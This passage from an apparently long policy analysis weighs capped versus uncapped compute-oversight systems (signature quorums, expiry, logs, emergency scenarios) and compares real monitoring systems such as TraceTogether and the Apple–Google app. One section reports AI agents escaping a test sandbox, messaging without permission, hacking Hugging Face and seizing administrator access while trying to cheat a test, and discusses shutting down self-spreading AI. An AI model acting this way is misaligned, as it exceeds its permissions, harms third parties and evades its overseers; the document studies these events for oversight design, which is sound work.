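In the worked example of a standing system, oversight was worth 12 units before any harm from misuse. If the quorum sometimes refuses a warranted request and the government then has to improvise, the value falls to 11.1 units with three required signatures out of five, 8.1 with four and 1.9 with all five. If the signatories also receive one unwarranted request during the system's life, and approving it would do 100 units of harm, the values become 5.3, 7.4 and 1.9 respectively, which makes four of five the best rule. Unanimity would be better than four of five only if the signatories expected about ten or more such requests.

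These results assume that the signatories decide independently. Suppose instead that one unwarranted request in ten comes during a panic in which all five approve, and that each signatory independently approves one in nine of the rest. Each still approves 20% of unwarranted requests, so their individual records look the same as before, but requiring all five signatures now lets through 10% of those requests. The system is worth 0.1 units with three signatures, −2.0 with four and −8.1 with five. Its value falls because requiring more signatures blocks more warranted requests but almost no additional unwarranted ones.

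If one government controls three of the five signatories, it can meet a three-signature quorum alone, and 20% of unwarranted requests pass instead of 5.8%. Requiring four signatures reduces this to 7.2%, because at least one signatory outside the government's control must also agree. If the government is determined to abuse the system, unwarranted requests always pass with three signatures required, 36% of the time with four, and 4% of the time with all five.

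Requiring extra signatures helps when a minority or majority of the signatories has been captured, but not when they all share the same fear. To guard against a shared fear, the signatories need separate sources of evidence, such as their own technical staff with access to the dangerous model. Rival states make sensible signatories because they are unlikely to answer to the same government, but they may still share interests, such as keeping powerful AI out of everyone else's hands.

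The arithmetic reverses for licences that keep a chip running, because the harmful act is withholding a signature. If a chip needs licences from all five signatories and each wrongly withholds one with probability 0.2, the chip stops 67% of the time. If any single licence is enough, it stops 0.03% of the time. Aarne and Petrie suggest the single licence as a safeguard. But under that rule, stopping the chip in a real emergency would require all five to withhold, which happens only 32.8% of the time if each does so with probability 0.8.

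### Delays, expiry, logs and open designs

A legislature or a designer can add other protections to the quorum.

| Measure | Effect on an abuse | How a quorum could get round it | Cost in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before a change takes effect | Slows it | First pass an update that removes the delay | No help if the danger comes sooner |
| Expiry date | Stops it once the quorum no longer supports it | Renew it | May end a power that people still need |
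| Public log of updates | Reveals it | Sign updates outside the log, if chips accept them | Very little |
| Open design | Reveals hidden powers | Build chips that differ from the published design | None directly |

A delay before a rule change takes effect gives companies time to go to court and voters time to object, but it does not give either the power to block the change. The delay also has to apply to its own removal, or the signatories will abolish it first and then change the other rules without waiting. The main difficulty is that a 30-day delay would prevent the signatories from tightening the rules in time to respond to an emergency that unfolds in a week.

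Delaying only some changes would reduce that drawback. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a number within an agreed range, such as the size of permitted training runs, could need fewer signatures than rewriting the system. Delays could follow the same distinction, so that the signatories could lower the limit within minutes, while new code or a new list of signatories would wait a month. A government would then get its emergency ceiling (level 5) at once, and any attempt to make the system permanently more powerful would become public well before it took effect.

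When flexHEG firmware expires, the chip locks or falls back on its baseline ruleset, so the expiry date puts pressure on the owner rather than the authority. This differs from an emergency law, whose expiry ends the restriction. For an expiry date to limit the authority, the chip would have to return to its earlier, lighter rules, which would require an exception to the usual protection against going back to old versions. The chip would also need a clock that neither the owner nor the authority could alter.

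With that kind of expiry, an abusive measure needs a new vote each time it comes up for renewal. In the example, an unwarranted tightening passes a three-of-five quorum twice in a row only 0.3% of the time if the votes are independent. They won't be, because a signatory who approved it once has a reason to defend that decision. Expiry also makes warranted measures harder to keep in place, even when everyone is honest. A warranted measure that needs an initial vote and three renewals in a year passes all four only 79% of the time. Data on emergency powers can help show how well expiry clauses have worked in law.

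A public log of every signed update would be useful only if nobody could sign in secret. A signature proves that a signatory approved an update, but it is much harder to prove that a signatory did not approve one. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signatory's key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number every signature in order. If the log then showed numbers 41, 42 and 44, everybody would know that number 43 existed. Chips could also reject any update missing from the log. That would stop secret abuse, but a quorum could still abuse its power openly.

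Open designs let outside experts look for hidden controls before anyone uses them, but experts find only what they can recognise. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards that experts could study freely. The finished chips also have to match the published design. If inspectors take apart one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered devices, but less than 10% for a batch of 100. A government that wanted to watch a single company might need to alter only a few devices, which is a good argument for the proposal to assign chips to buyers at random.

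Rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor for the same chip, which would work only if the two processors agreed. This would prevent either bloc from adding a secret power alone, but it would also let either bloc stop the chip by making its own processor disagree.

### Stolen keys and compelled signatures

A quorum gives some protection against theft, because a thief needs *k* keys. If each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets three of five is about one in 100,000. Independence is again doubtful, because a flaw in one popular make of secure storage could expose several keys together. A three-of-five system can also survive the loss of two keys, whereas if all five were required, losing one would block every later update.

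In 2024, Petrie and colleagues listed stolen and deleted keys as an unsolved problem. Such a key can be replaced only if someone can change the list of signatories, but a quorum could use the same power to dismantle a cap. Fixing the list in read-only code would protect the cap but rule out any replacement. A reasonable compromise is to let the other signatories suspend a key immediately but make them wait a month before appointing a replacement. The number of signatures required would stay the same during that month.

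A government may not need to steal a signing key if it can order the holder to use it. The best-known test of this was the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI, which wanted to get into the iPhone of a suspected terrorist in San Bernardino. iPhones accept only system software that Apple has signed, so the FBI asked a court to make Apple write and sign a version that would let investigators guess the passcode without limit. Apple challenged the FBI's legal right to demand this and warned of the risk to everybody's privacy. Before the district court could hear the case, the FBI hired a private party to break into the phone, which left the legal question open (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, 2024).

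For compute oversight, the case suggests counting legal systems as well as signatories. If three of five key-holders are American companies or agencies, one American court or statute might be able to compel all three, which would be equivalent to the column in the table where one government controls three. Key-holders in five countries with independent courts would be much harder to compel. It also helps if key-holders are allowed to speak publicly. Apple could publicize the FBI's demand, but a key-holder under a secrecy order could not warn the others.

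The FBI's workaround also shows that a government can sometimes get into a device without the manufacturer's signature. But it gave access to only one phone. A signed update that every chip accepts would reach all of them, so the keys to a flexHEG system would be worth far more effort to obtain than Apple's help was in 2016.

### What a government can demand of chipmakers

Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to resist if a government makes them put monitoring firmware on their chips, even if it collects nothing private. They see privacy rights and trade secrets as the main legal obstacles in the United States, and they recommend collecting only a few critical pieces of information, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, or snapshots of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The weights are probably a leading developer's most valuable secret, so collecting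 them would go well beyond light oversight, even though lawyers drew up the list with privacy in mind.

The unanswered question from 2016 limits a government less than it might seem to. The FBI relied on an old general law about court orders because no statute specifically covered its demand. A legislature that wanted flexHEG could pass a specific statute, and the courts would then ask whether it was constitutional.

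A government can also avoid compulsion. The overview volume recommends making hardware security features a condition of export licences and government purchases. A chipmaker that agrees to the condition so it can sell abroad has much weaker grounds for complaint than Apple had. Very few firms design advanced AI chips, so such a condition could put update keys on most of the world's new chips without any court deciding whether a government may demand those keys.

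## Emergency scenarios: what a capped system could still do

How much protection is lost to a cap depends on the emergency. Three possible emergencies would require quite different actions from an overseer. In the first, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating other software) running in a company's data centres act without authorisation. In the second, the United States and China suddenly agree to slow the training of frontier models. In the third, a government discovers a large, undeclared cluster of AI chips.

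| Emergency | Information | Power | Coverage | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised agents | What the agents are doing, and on which machines | Stop particular jobs or a whole site | One company, plus any outside machines the agents have reached | Minutes to hours |
| Sudden agreement | How many chips each country has, where they are and what they are running | Limit training and admit the other country's inspectors | Nearly all training-capable chips in both countries | Days for the first limits, months for thorough checks |
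| Undeclared cluster | Which chips are missing from the records, where they are and what they have run | Enter the site and shut it down | Chips that are outside the system by definition | Weeks, if a training run lasts months |

### Agents acting without authorisation

A small version of the first emergency happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta have since said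 their own models also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. According to its technical report that August, a security alert on June 27 led staff to find agents passing messages through an internal software service. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 they found that agents had taken control of the service, so they took it offline the same day and made repairs. The tests resumed on July 7. The people in charge of handling incidents did not yet realise how significant the agents' messages were.

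According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI then asked, as a customer, whether the attackers had reached its own data. After another alert on July 19, OpenAI's investigators found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face for help cancelling the credentials and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

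The bottleneck was detecting the attack and judging how serious the alerts were. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time. It did so on July 20, soon after looking into the new alert, but the attack had been over for a week by then. Hugging Face had ended it two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues also found that activity against Hugging Face fell on July 12, partly because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs.

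Once OpenAI did act, the shutdown took more than a week. By July 23 its staff reported that they had shut down every job using the main model and closely related models, but on July 29 they found one more version and shut it down too. OpenAI was still building tools that could halt tests across the company at once.

Compute oversight at levels 1 to 3 would have added almost nothing. A known company held the chips, and the tests would have appeared as ordinary research in a report of aggregate use. Auditors at level 4 would have seen which model ran and for how long, but this would have matched an authorised test. To recognise the danger, someone had to see what the agents were writing and doing. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that the monitoring software it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.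 To get the same warning directly, a government would also have to read the models' reasoning, which is far more intrusive than light oversight.

A duty to report incidents would have been more useful and much less intrusive. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, so a shared contact point for such cases might have connected the two investigations sooner.

Outside authorities would also find it hard to act faster than a well-prepared company. OpenAI now aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes when its monitors flag dangerous behaviour. If the staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, its policy is to pause the activity. The July attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that serious alerts now reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

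Remote disabling (level 6) would matter more if a company refused to act or had lost control of its machines. On July 19 the agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. The company could still have cut the electricity. An off-switch outside the company's network would be another safeguard, but agents with this kind of access might find the keys to it if anyone stored them on that network.

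This incident is weak evidence about more capable agents, because these agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to keep themselves running. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) think that an AI system spreading by itself would be fairly straightforward to shut down while it remained in data centres. They are unsure whether anyone could shut it down once it had spread widely across personal computers, and the last resorts they suggest studying include switching off parts of the electricity grid. Off-switches in AI chips would not affect those computers.

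### A sudden agreement to slow training

In the second emergency, trust matters more than speed. Each government can order its own companies to stop training within days, but neither will keep the order in force for long unless it can check that the other is doing the same.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors could do this without any new technology. Under its proposal for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would get access to the leading AI companies of both countries. They could question staff, examine hardware and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but not change anything. They might check whether any of the jobs that used the most compute was automated research into more capable models. The companies already keep most of these records. The article cites as a precedent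 the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

Nobody has tried this at an AI company, and it would be extremely intrusive. The inspectors would read a company's mail rather than just check how it divides its compute, as Lifland's auditors would. The article's response is that both countries can already steal much of this information. That may persuade governments, but it is less likely to persuade the companies, or critics who worry about what their own government might later do with the access.

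A system capped at level 3 would give inspectors a head start. Each government could hand over a list of its chips on the first day, and the inspectors could start by checking it against what they found in the data centres. The system could not verify or limit what the chips were doing, so inspectors and legal orders would still have to do both.

Neither country would accept chip controls that the other could update alone. If every update needed both countries' signatures and expired on a set date, the controls would make the agreement easier to enforce. But the two governments would have to install such a system years before they needed it, when they might see little reason to cooperate.

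Inference-only chips would suit this emergency well if factories had already been making them for some years. Otherwise, the two governments would have to restrict ordinary chips to inference quickly. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that this might not slow training much, because a large part of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, is itself inference. It estimates that stronger checks might take about a year to put in place, although its author later thought engineers could develop them at short notice.

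### An undeclared cluster

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips into the system, and finding chips that are already outside it. As dangerous training comes to need less compute, they expect the third task to fail first, because a small site looks like any other building. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, so they would probably detect a hidden cluster of 50,000 but might miss one of 5,000.

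Off-switches are of limited use against a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable as a last resort, but only because every chip in their system sits in a monitored facility. If the authority refused to license chips it couldn't locate, those that need regular licences would stop by themselves, but a hidden cluster might consist entirely of older chips that need no licence.

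Even an ownership register (level 1) would be a real help. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belonged to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. If every new chip had been registered from then on, and the total stock had grown 3.3-fold a year, the untraced chips would have fallen from 22% of the stock to 7% after one year and 2% after two. They could still do as much computing as before, but they would matter less as the registered stock grew.

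A state that wanted a secret cluster would leave it off its own register. Other governments would need the chipmakers' sales records to notice the omission. AI Frontiers recommends comparing those records with the compute each country declares, then using satellite images and electricity data as a further check.

Level 3 oversight gives nobody the right to enter a building. A government can send the police and cut the power if the cluster is in its own country. If the cluster is abroad, the government needs a treaty that allows inspections, or enough influence to obtain one. The largest training runs last months, so there may be time for that, but the search could use up much of it.

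### How five arrangements compare

In the table, freely updatable rules are rules a single authority can change at will. The first two rows assume that most chips in use already have the necessary hardware.

| Arrangement | Unauthorised agents | Sudden US–China agreement | Undeclared cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely updatable rules | Yes, once someone detects the agents | Only if both countries trust whoever sends the updates | Partly: can stop chips that need licences, but not older ones |
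| Quorum with expiry | Only if the signatories have agreed the response beforehand | Yes, if both countries are signatories | Partly, for the same reason, and more slowly |
| Information only (capped at level 3) | No: the company must act, or someone must cut the power | Partly: supplies the list of chips, while inspectors check use | Partly: reveals missing chips, while others must find and enter the site |
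| Inference-only chips | No: agents run by inference | Yes for new chips; older ones still need checks | Partly: limits what new chips can do, but does not find old ones |
| No standing system | Only through the company or the power supply | A rough first version, through inspectors | Only if satellites or informants find the site |

A cap at level 3 gives up less than the table might suggest, because governments can supply much of the missing power by other means. A legislature can order companies to stop, and a cloud company can cut off a customer. But nobody can quickly reconstruct years of missing records. In the second and third emergencies, a capped system would make improvised measures more effective.

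Improvised measures are also blunt. *If you can't trust then verify* points out that governments could in theory stop the development of powerful AI at any time by seizing or destroying all the chips capable of training it. That would also end the chips' beneficial uses. Similarly, cutting off a data centre's electricity would disrupt any hospital or bank that relies on the data centre. Officials who know this may wait too long to act, so a system that can stop one use and leave the others running is valuable even to a government that could already stop them all.

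### Improvising, and what takes too long to improvise

The case for improvising starts from how governments behave when frightened. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about five years from the first negotiations to entry into force, whereas the Cuban Missile Crisis was over in thirteen days. A president who suddenly became convinced that superintelligence was close would have to rely on existing spies, satellites, inspectors and export records. With these, the United States and China might reach a rough interim deal, which would only have to last until engineers had built something better. The engineers would by then have far more money and colleagues than they have today, so on this view work on elaborate chip controls can wait.

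Even if this argument is right, a lot must be prepared in advance. Inspectors need an agreed procedure and a list of sites, and analysts need records to compare with their satellite images. But the argument does count against putting scarce effort now into hardware that would not be ready, or trusted, when the crisis came. The Hugging Face incident gives it some support, since OpenAI's staff shut down their models with ordinary administrative tools once they understood what was happening.

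However, some measures may take longer to build than a crisis allows. Barnett and colleagues at MIRI list 35 technical measures that a halt might require and rate how close each is to being usable. The table summarises their list.

| Purpose | No technological obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Track shipments; inspect data centres, or monitor them continuously | Gather chips at declared sites | Chips that report their own location |
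| Control manufacture | Watch for new chip factories; verify that factories have closed | Restrict equipment and materials; inspect factories | Verify that new chips contain the required controls |
| Monitor use of chips | Set compute limits; monitor or restrict whole data centres | Set capability limits; decide which sites to watch; inference-only chips | Controls in chips or software; limits on consumer chips |
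| Monitor companies by other means | Reports on capabilities; outside tests; espionage; whistleblowers | Safety inspections; resident auditors | Automated auditors |
| Stop models spreading | Controlled access; limits on open release | Protect models and research secrets from theft | Models that run only on certain chips or resist retraining |
| Restrict research | Track key researchers; instruct AI models not to help | Define banned research; monitor researchers' computers | None |

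They rate 15 of the measures as ready, 12 as needing significant work and eight as lacking a working prototype. The ratings date from 2025, and location checks in particular have advanced since. They also cover only technological readiness, so a measure can count as ready even if no government would agree to it.

Both sides can cite this list. The ready measures include nearly everything in the rough interim deal, such as tracking shipments and inspecting data centres, so a government could improvise a first, blunt halt. Most of the measures without a prototype would make a halt more selective or less dependent on people. Barnett and colleagues conclude that governments should develop this technology before they need it and soon begin tracking AI hardware internationally, because delay will make tracking harder. The need for tracking is the best-supported part of their reply, since an interim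 deal would also rely on tracking records.

The last row of the list should worry civil-liberties critics more than any register of chips. If researchers keep finding ways to train models with less compute, limits on chips will gradually lose their effect, and a government that wanted to maintain a halt might have to monitor the researchers themselves. A cap on compute oversight would not prevent this. Barnett and colleagues argue that targeted oversight now could reduce government intrusion later, because regulating dangerous AI after companies have deployed it would require much more invasive measures. Their argument is plausible if early action prevents a dangerous system, but early oversight would not stop a government from adding the later measures anyway.

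IFP, an American think tank, takes a position between the two. It recommends that the United States start preparing verification measures now through its AI dialogue with China, to "create option value for international cooperation". Two governments could agree on inspection procedures without installing anything in a chip.

### When a cap is worth its cost

The standing system in the earlier example had a protective benefit of 15 units and a cost of 3, so it was worth 12 before any harm from misuse. If misuse has a probability of 0.2 and would do 40 units of harm, the expected harm is 8 units and the system is worth 4. Now suppose that a cap keeps 60% of the protective benefit, or 9 units, and cuts the probability of misuse to 0.05. The expected harm falls to 2 units, so the capped system is also worth 9 − 3 − 2 = 4.

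Changing one assumption at a time breaks the tie. All the values are invented.

| Assumptions | Uncapped | Capped |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of an emergency, misuse harm of 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Misuse harm of 80 | −4 | 2 |
| 10% chance of an emergency | 19 | 13 |
| Improvised measures avert 30% of the loss instead of 10% | −6 | −2 |

If misuse would be worse, only the capped system is worth building. If an emergency is more likely, the uncapped system is better. In the last row, improvised measures work so well that the standing system's protective benefit falls from 15 to 5, so a government should build neither system.

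To state the general condition, let *B* be the protective benefit without a cap and *k* the share of it that the cap keeps. Let *m* be the probability of misuse without the cap, *m*′ the probability with it, and *H* the harm that misuse would do. If both systems cost the same, the cap pays when

(*m* − *m*′) × *H* > (1 − *k*) × *B*.

The left side is the expected misuse that the cap prevents, and the right side is the protection lost because of the cap. Both are 6 in the first row. The capped system must also be worth having, so *k* × *B* must exceed its cost plus *m*′ × *H*. The last row of the table meets the first condition but not the second. The capped system in that row would break even if it cost 1 unit instead of 3, and a register would probably cost less than a network of off-switches.

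The share *k* is hard to estimate because it depends on which emergencies one expects. Suppose that of the 15 units of protective benefit, 3 come from emergencies with agents, 7 from sudden agreements and 5 from undeclared clusters. If a cap at level 3 keeps 0, 5 and 4 of these, it keeps 9 units in total, which is the 60% in the example. The cap loses little benefit in emergencies with agents because even the uncapped system adds little there, as the Hugging Face incident suggests. But someone who expects future agents to resist shutdown might assign 9 of the 15 units to those emergencies and 3 to each of the other two kinds. If the cap still kept none of the 9 and kept 2 of the 3 units in each other kind, only 4 units would remain. The capped system would then be worth −1, while the uncapped one would still be worth 4.

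Politics can favour the cap even when this calculation doesn't. Let *r* be the chance that a legislature would accept only a capped system, and suppose that it would otherwise accept either kind. Supporters should then propose the capped system if

value with the cap > (1 − *r*) × value without it.

With a 10% chance of an emergency, the values are 13 and 19, so the capped proposal is better if *r* is more than about 32%. This assumes that a rejected proposal leaves the country with no system. If supporters could propose a capped version immediately after a rejection, they would lose less by asking for the uncapped one first. But legislators who had just seen the first bill might doubt that the cap would last.

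## Case histories of other monitoring systems

Volokh's mechanisms explain how a limited system could expand, but only the history of real systems can show whether limits hold when someone wants to remove them. The table compares six such systems on four questions.

| System | What officials promised | What limited it | What happened under pressure | What the limit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether, Singapore | Contact tracing only | At first a promise, later a statute | Police had access from the start; Parliament then narrowed it | Nothing that anyone has measured |
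| Apple–Google system, England and Wales | No tracking of location | Software and the companies' terms | The companies blocked an update | Faster warnings about venues |
| US phone records, Section 215 | Records relevant to an investigation | Secret court orders | It grew in secret, and Congress ended it after a leak | Almost nothing, according to an oversight board |
| German lorry tolls | Tolling only | A statute that overrides police powers | Ministers tried to open the data and failed | Evidence in some serious crimes |
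| Nuclear safeguards | Checks on declared material | Agreements with each state | Inspectors gained wider powers after 1991 | Inspectors missed Iraq's hidden programme |
| Clipper chip | Access only with legal authority | Keys split between two agencies | Companies and the public rejected it | It never came into wide use |

COVID-19 contact tracing is the closest comparison with compute oversight, because governments facing the same emergency at the same time chose different limits.

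### TraceTogether

A contact-tracing app uses Bluetooth, a short-range radio, to record which other phones have been nearby. When someone tests positive, the app helps warn the people they recently met. In a centralised design, the infected person's phone sends its record of encounters to the health ministry, which can identify the contacts.

Singapore chose a centralised design and launched TraceTogether on 20 March 2020. Its privacy statement, quoted by The Diplomat (2021), promised that the government would use the data solely for contact tracing. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told Parliament the same on 5 June, in a reply published as *TraceTogether Programme* (2020). The app also had technical safeguards. Each phone encrypted its record and deleted entries after 25 days, and the health ministry saw the record only if the owner tested positive.

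But no law supported the promise, and an older law contradicted it. Under Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code, the police can order anyone to hand over data for a criminal investigation. According to Mothership (2021), a member of the public asked Balakrishnan in late October 2020 whether he was sure the police couldn't use the data in murder cases. His staff checked and told him that the police could, and had already asked for it once. Ministers then spent about two months discussing whether to exempt the data. The public found out on 4 January 2021, when Desmond Tan, a junior minister, answered a question in parliament (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question*, 2021). The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), Balakrishnan admitted that he "had not thought of" the code when he made his promise.

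The police had the power to demand data from TraceTogether, Singapore's contact-tracing app, from the day it launched. The minister didn't know this, and nobody decided to expand the app's use. A compute register could have the same problem because most countries have general laws that let police, courts or tax officials demand records. A promise to limit the register's use means little unless the law that creates the register also exempts it from those powers.

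The public reaction led the government to narrow police access. On 8 January it acknowledged its error and promised legislation in a statement from the digital ministry, MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). The bill reached Parliament on 1 February under an urgent procedure. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) explains that the bill let the police use the data only for seven categories of serious crime, such as terrorism, murder, kidnapping and rape, regardless of any other law. Officials who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000 or two years in prison, and agencies had to delete personal data once the pandemic was over.

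Some members of parliament wanted a longer list of offences that included molestation. In his closing speech, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), Tan refused because he considered such offences less serious than those in the seven categories. The police therefore ended up with less access than the old law gave them, but more than the government had originally said they would have.

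A complete exemption would not have deprived the police of any evidence up to that point. Tan said that their only request had concerned a murder in May 2020 and had produced nothing useful because the suspect hadn't installed the app. He also described a hypothetical terrorist attack in which the data might identify the other attackers. One request is too few to show how often such a case would arise.

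It is harder to tell whether the broken promise made contact tracing less effective. Balakrishnan reported that in the following month 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while 390,000 joined the programme. But registration became a poor measure of trust, because from May 2021 people had to check in at higher-risk venues. *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore* (Chow, Lim and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of the high uptake to the link with entry rules.

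People still had a choice about uploading their records. Chow and colleagues found that 93.3% of people who tested positive between August 2021 and February 2022 had a registered device, but only 52.2% of those uploaded their data. They suggest this was because fewer people received a call from an official encouraging them to upload, and because many were tired of the pandemic. The study can't show whether police access also discouraged people from uploading. A compute register might have the same problem if companies registered every chip, as the law required, but volunteered as little as possible about how they used the chips.

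TraceTogether did speed up contact tracing. In February 2021 the digital ministry said that the app and other digital tools had cut the average time from four days to less than one and a half. In the later period, fully automatic warnings went out 18.3 hours after officials registered a case, compared with 28.1 hours when human tracers worked with the app's data, but the automatic warnings were less accurate. Only 3.6% of people who received one later tested positive, compared with 6.2% or 12.5% of those whom human tracers contacted, depending on the type of notice. The researchers, several of whom worked for the health ministry or the government's technology agency, did not estimate how many infections the system prevented.

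The end of the programme is particularly relevant to compute oversight because Singapore first kept the system on standby. In February 2023 the government stopped collecting check-in data and no longer required infected people to submit their records. It deleted past identifiable data but kept people's registration details so that it could restart the system if a more dangerous variant appeared (gov.sg's *Exiting the Acute Phase of Pandemic*). Less than a year later, ministers decided that they no longer needed the standby system, and by February 2024 the government had deleted the registration details and dismantled the servers, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

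The police will keep the data from the 2020 murder case indefinitely, in case someone challenges the conviction. Otherwise the duty to delete data worked, and the standby system did not become permanent. The law helped by assigning a named minister to declare when the need was over. An emergency that has not happened yet has no end date, so a minister in charge of standby compute oversight would find it much harder to say that the danger had passed.

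### The Apple–Google system

Apple and Google built a decentralised contact-tracing design into their phones' operating systems in spring 2020. Phones exchange random codes that change every few minutes. An infected person can choose to upload the keys that generated their phone's recent codes. Other phones download those keys and check them against the codes they have received. The matching happens on the phones, so the health authority never learns who met whom.

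Part of the limit was contractual. An app could have requested the phone's location, but Google (2020) prohibited this in its terms of 4 May. The terms also prohibited police use and any sharing of the data with government agencies for purposes other than the response to COVID-19.

The British government at first wanted a central database, which would have given it more options for analysis. But without Apple's help, its app kept going inactive on iPhones. The Independent reported that officials had admitted the app detected only 4% of contacts on iPhones and 75% on Android phones, whereas the Apple–Google model detected 99% on both. In June 2020 the government switched to the companies' system, and launched the new app in England and Wales on 24 September. Singapore had the same problem with iPhones but got around the companies' rules by making its own hardware, a wearable token.

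The rules came under pressure in April 2021, when shops and outdoor hospitality were about to reopen. Users of the English and Welsh app could scan a code at the door of a venue, and their phones kept a list of visits. If the local authority reported an outbreak at a venue, the app checked the list on each phone and warned users who had been there. By 20 January, officials had flagged venues for only 226 events. An update due on 8 April would have asked people who tested positive to upload their lists, so that warnings could go out without waiting for the local authority.

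Apple and Google blocked a contact-tracing app feature that would have let users upload location data. Meyer (2021) explains in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles* that the companies' rules did not let contact-tracing apps collect such data. The rule applied even though uploading was optional. Because it had no exception for harmless uses, the companies did not have to decide whether this one was harmless. This made the limit strong, but it also blocked something many users might have welcomed.

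Nobody has measured how much was lost because of the block. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) does not evaluate venue check-in because the app's anonymous data contained too little information about it. A strict limit on data can thus make it hard to measure how much the limit reduces a system's usefulness, and a capped compute system would probably have the same drawback.

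Scotland avoided the conflict with a separate check-in app, launched in December 2020, that did share people's visits. A government can still build another system when one is capped, but it has to attract users to the new one. In a statement after the block, Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, said that people should be concerned about the companies' power to stop a government, but also about the government's desire for personal data.

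A chipmaker could play a similar part in compute oversight by refusing to sign any update that went beyond an agreed level. This would probably work less well than it did in the British case, because Britain needed the cooperation of two foreign companies. In its 2016 dispute with the FBI, Apple faced its own government, which could take it to court.

### What the capped app achieved

Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, used two methods to estimate how many infections the English and Welsh app prevented between its launch and the end of December 2020. About 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used the app regularly.

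| | Modelling | Comparison of neighbouring areas |
|---|---|---|
| Cases averted | 284,000 | 594,000 |
| Range | 108,000 to 450,000 | 317,000 to 914,000 |
| Deaths averted | 4,200 | 8,700 |

The researchers started from the 1.7 million warnings the app sent. About 6% of the people warned, or roughly 100,000, later tested positive. The researchers then estimated how many others those people would have infected, directly or indirectly, if they had carried on as normal. The result depends heavily on how well people obeyed the advice to stay at home, which surveys measured badly. The central estimate assumes that quarantine prevented 61% of onward infections, and the range shows how the estimate changes under other assumptions.

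The second method compared neighbouring local authorities that had similar case numbers before the launch but different levels of app use. Areas where more people used the app had fewer cases. The range for this estimate is a 95% confidence interval. But people who install a health app may also be more careful in other ways, and the estimate is too high if the matching did not fully remove that difference. The model's estimate could be too low, since it omits people who kept their distance because they knew the app was running. Wymant and colleagues think the truth most likely lies between the two figures. Since 1.9 million cases occurred, the app would have prevented between 13% and 24% of the cases that would otherwise have happened.

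An accidental experiment supports the claim that the app was the cause. On 29 October 2020 its operators lowered the threshold for a warning, and each infected user then triggered 2.9 times as many warnings. The app's estimated effect grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Kendall and colleagues estimated that the app averted about one million cases over its whole first year (range 450,000 to 1.4 million). Both teams included staff of Zühlke Engineering, which helped to build the app, so an independent evaluation would be useful.

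The estimates don't show how much of an uncapped app's value the capped app kept, because no uncapped app ran in England and Wales at the same time. But the alternative that the government had tried missed nearly all contacts on iPhones. An app needed the companies' technical help to work, and they gave it only to governments that accepted their limits, so the cap probably made this system more useful. A cap could do the same for compute oversight if chipmakers or rival states would cooperate only with a capped system.

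### Phone records under Section 215

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI ask a special court for business records. From 2006 the law required the records to be relevant to an authorised investigation, which an ordinary reader would take to mean the records of a suspect or someone close to one.

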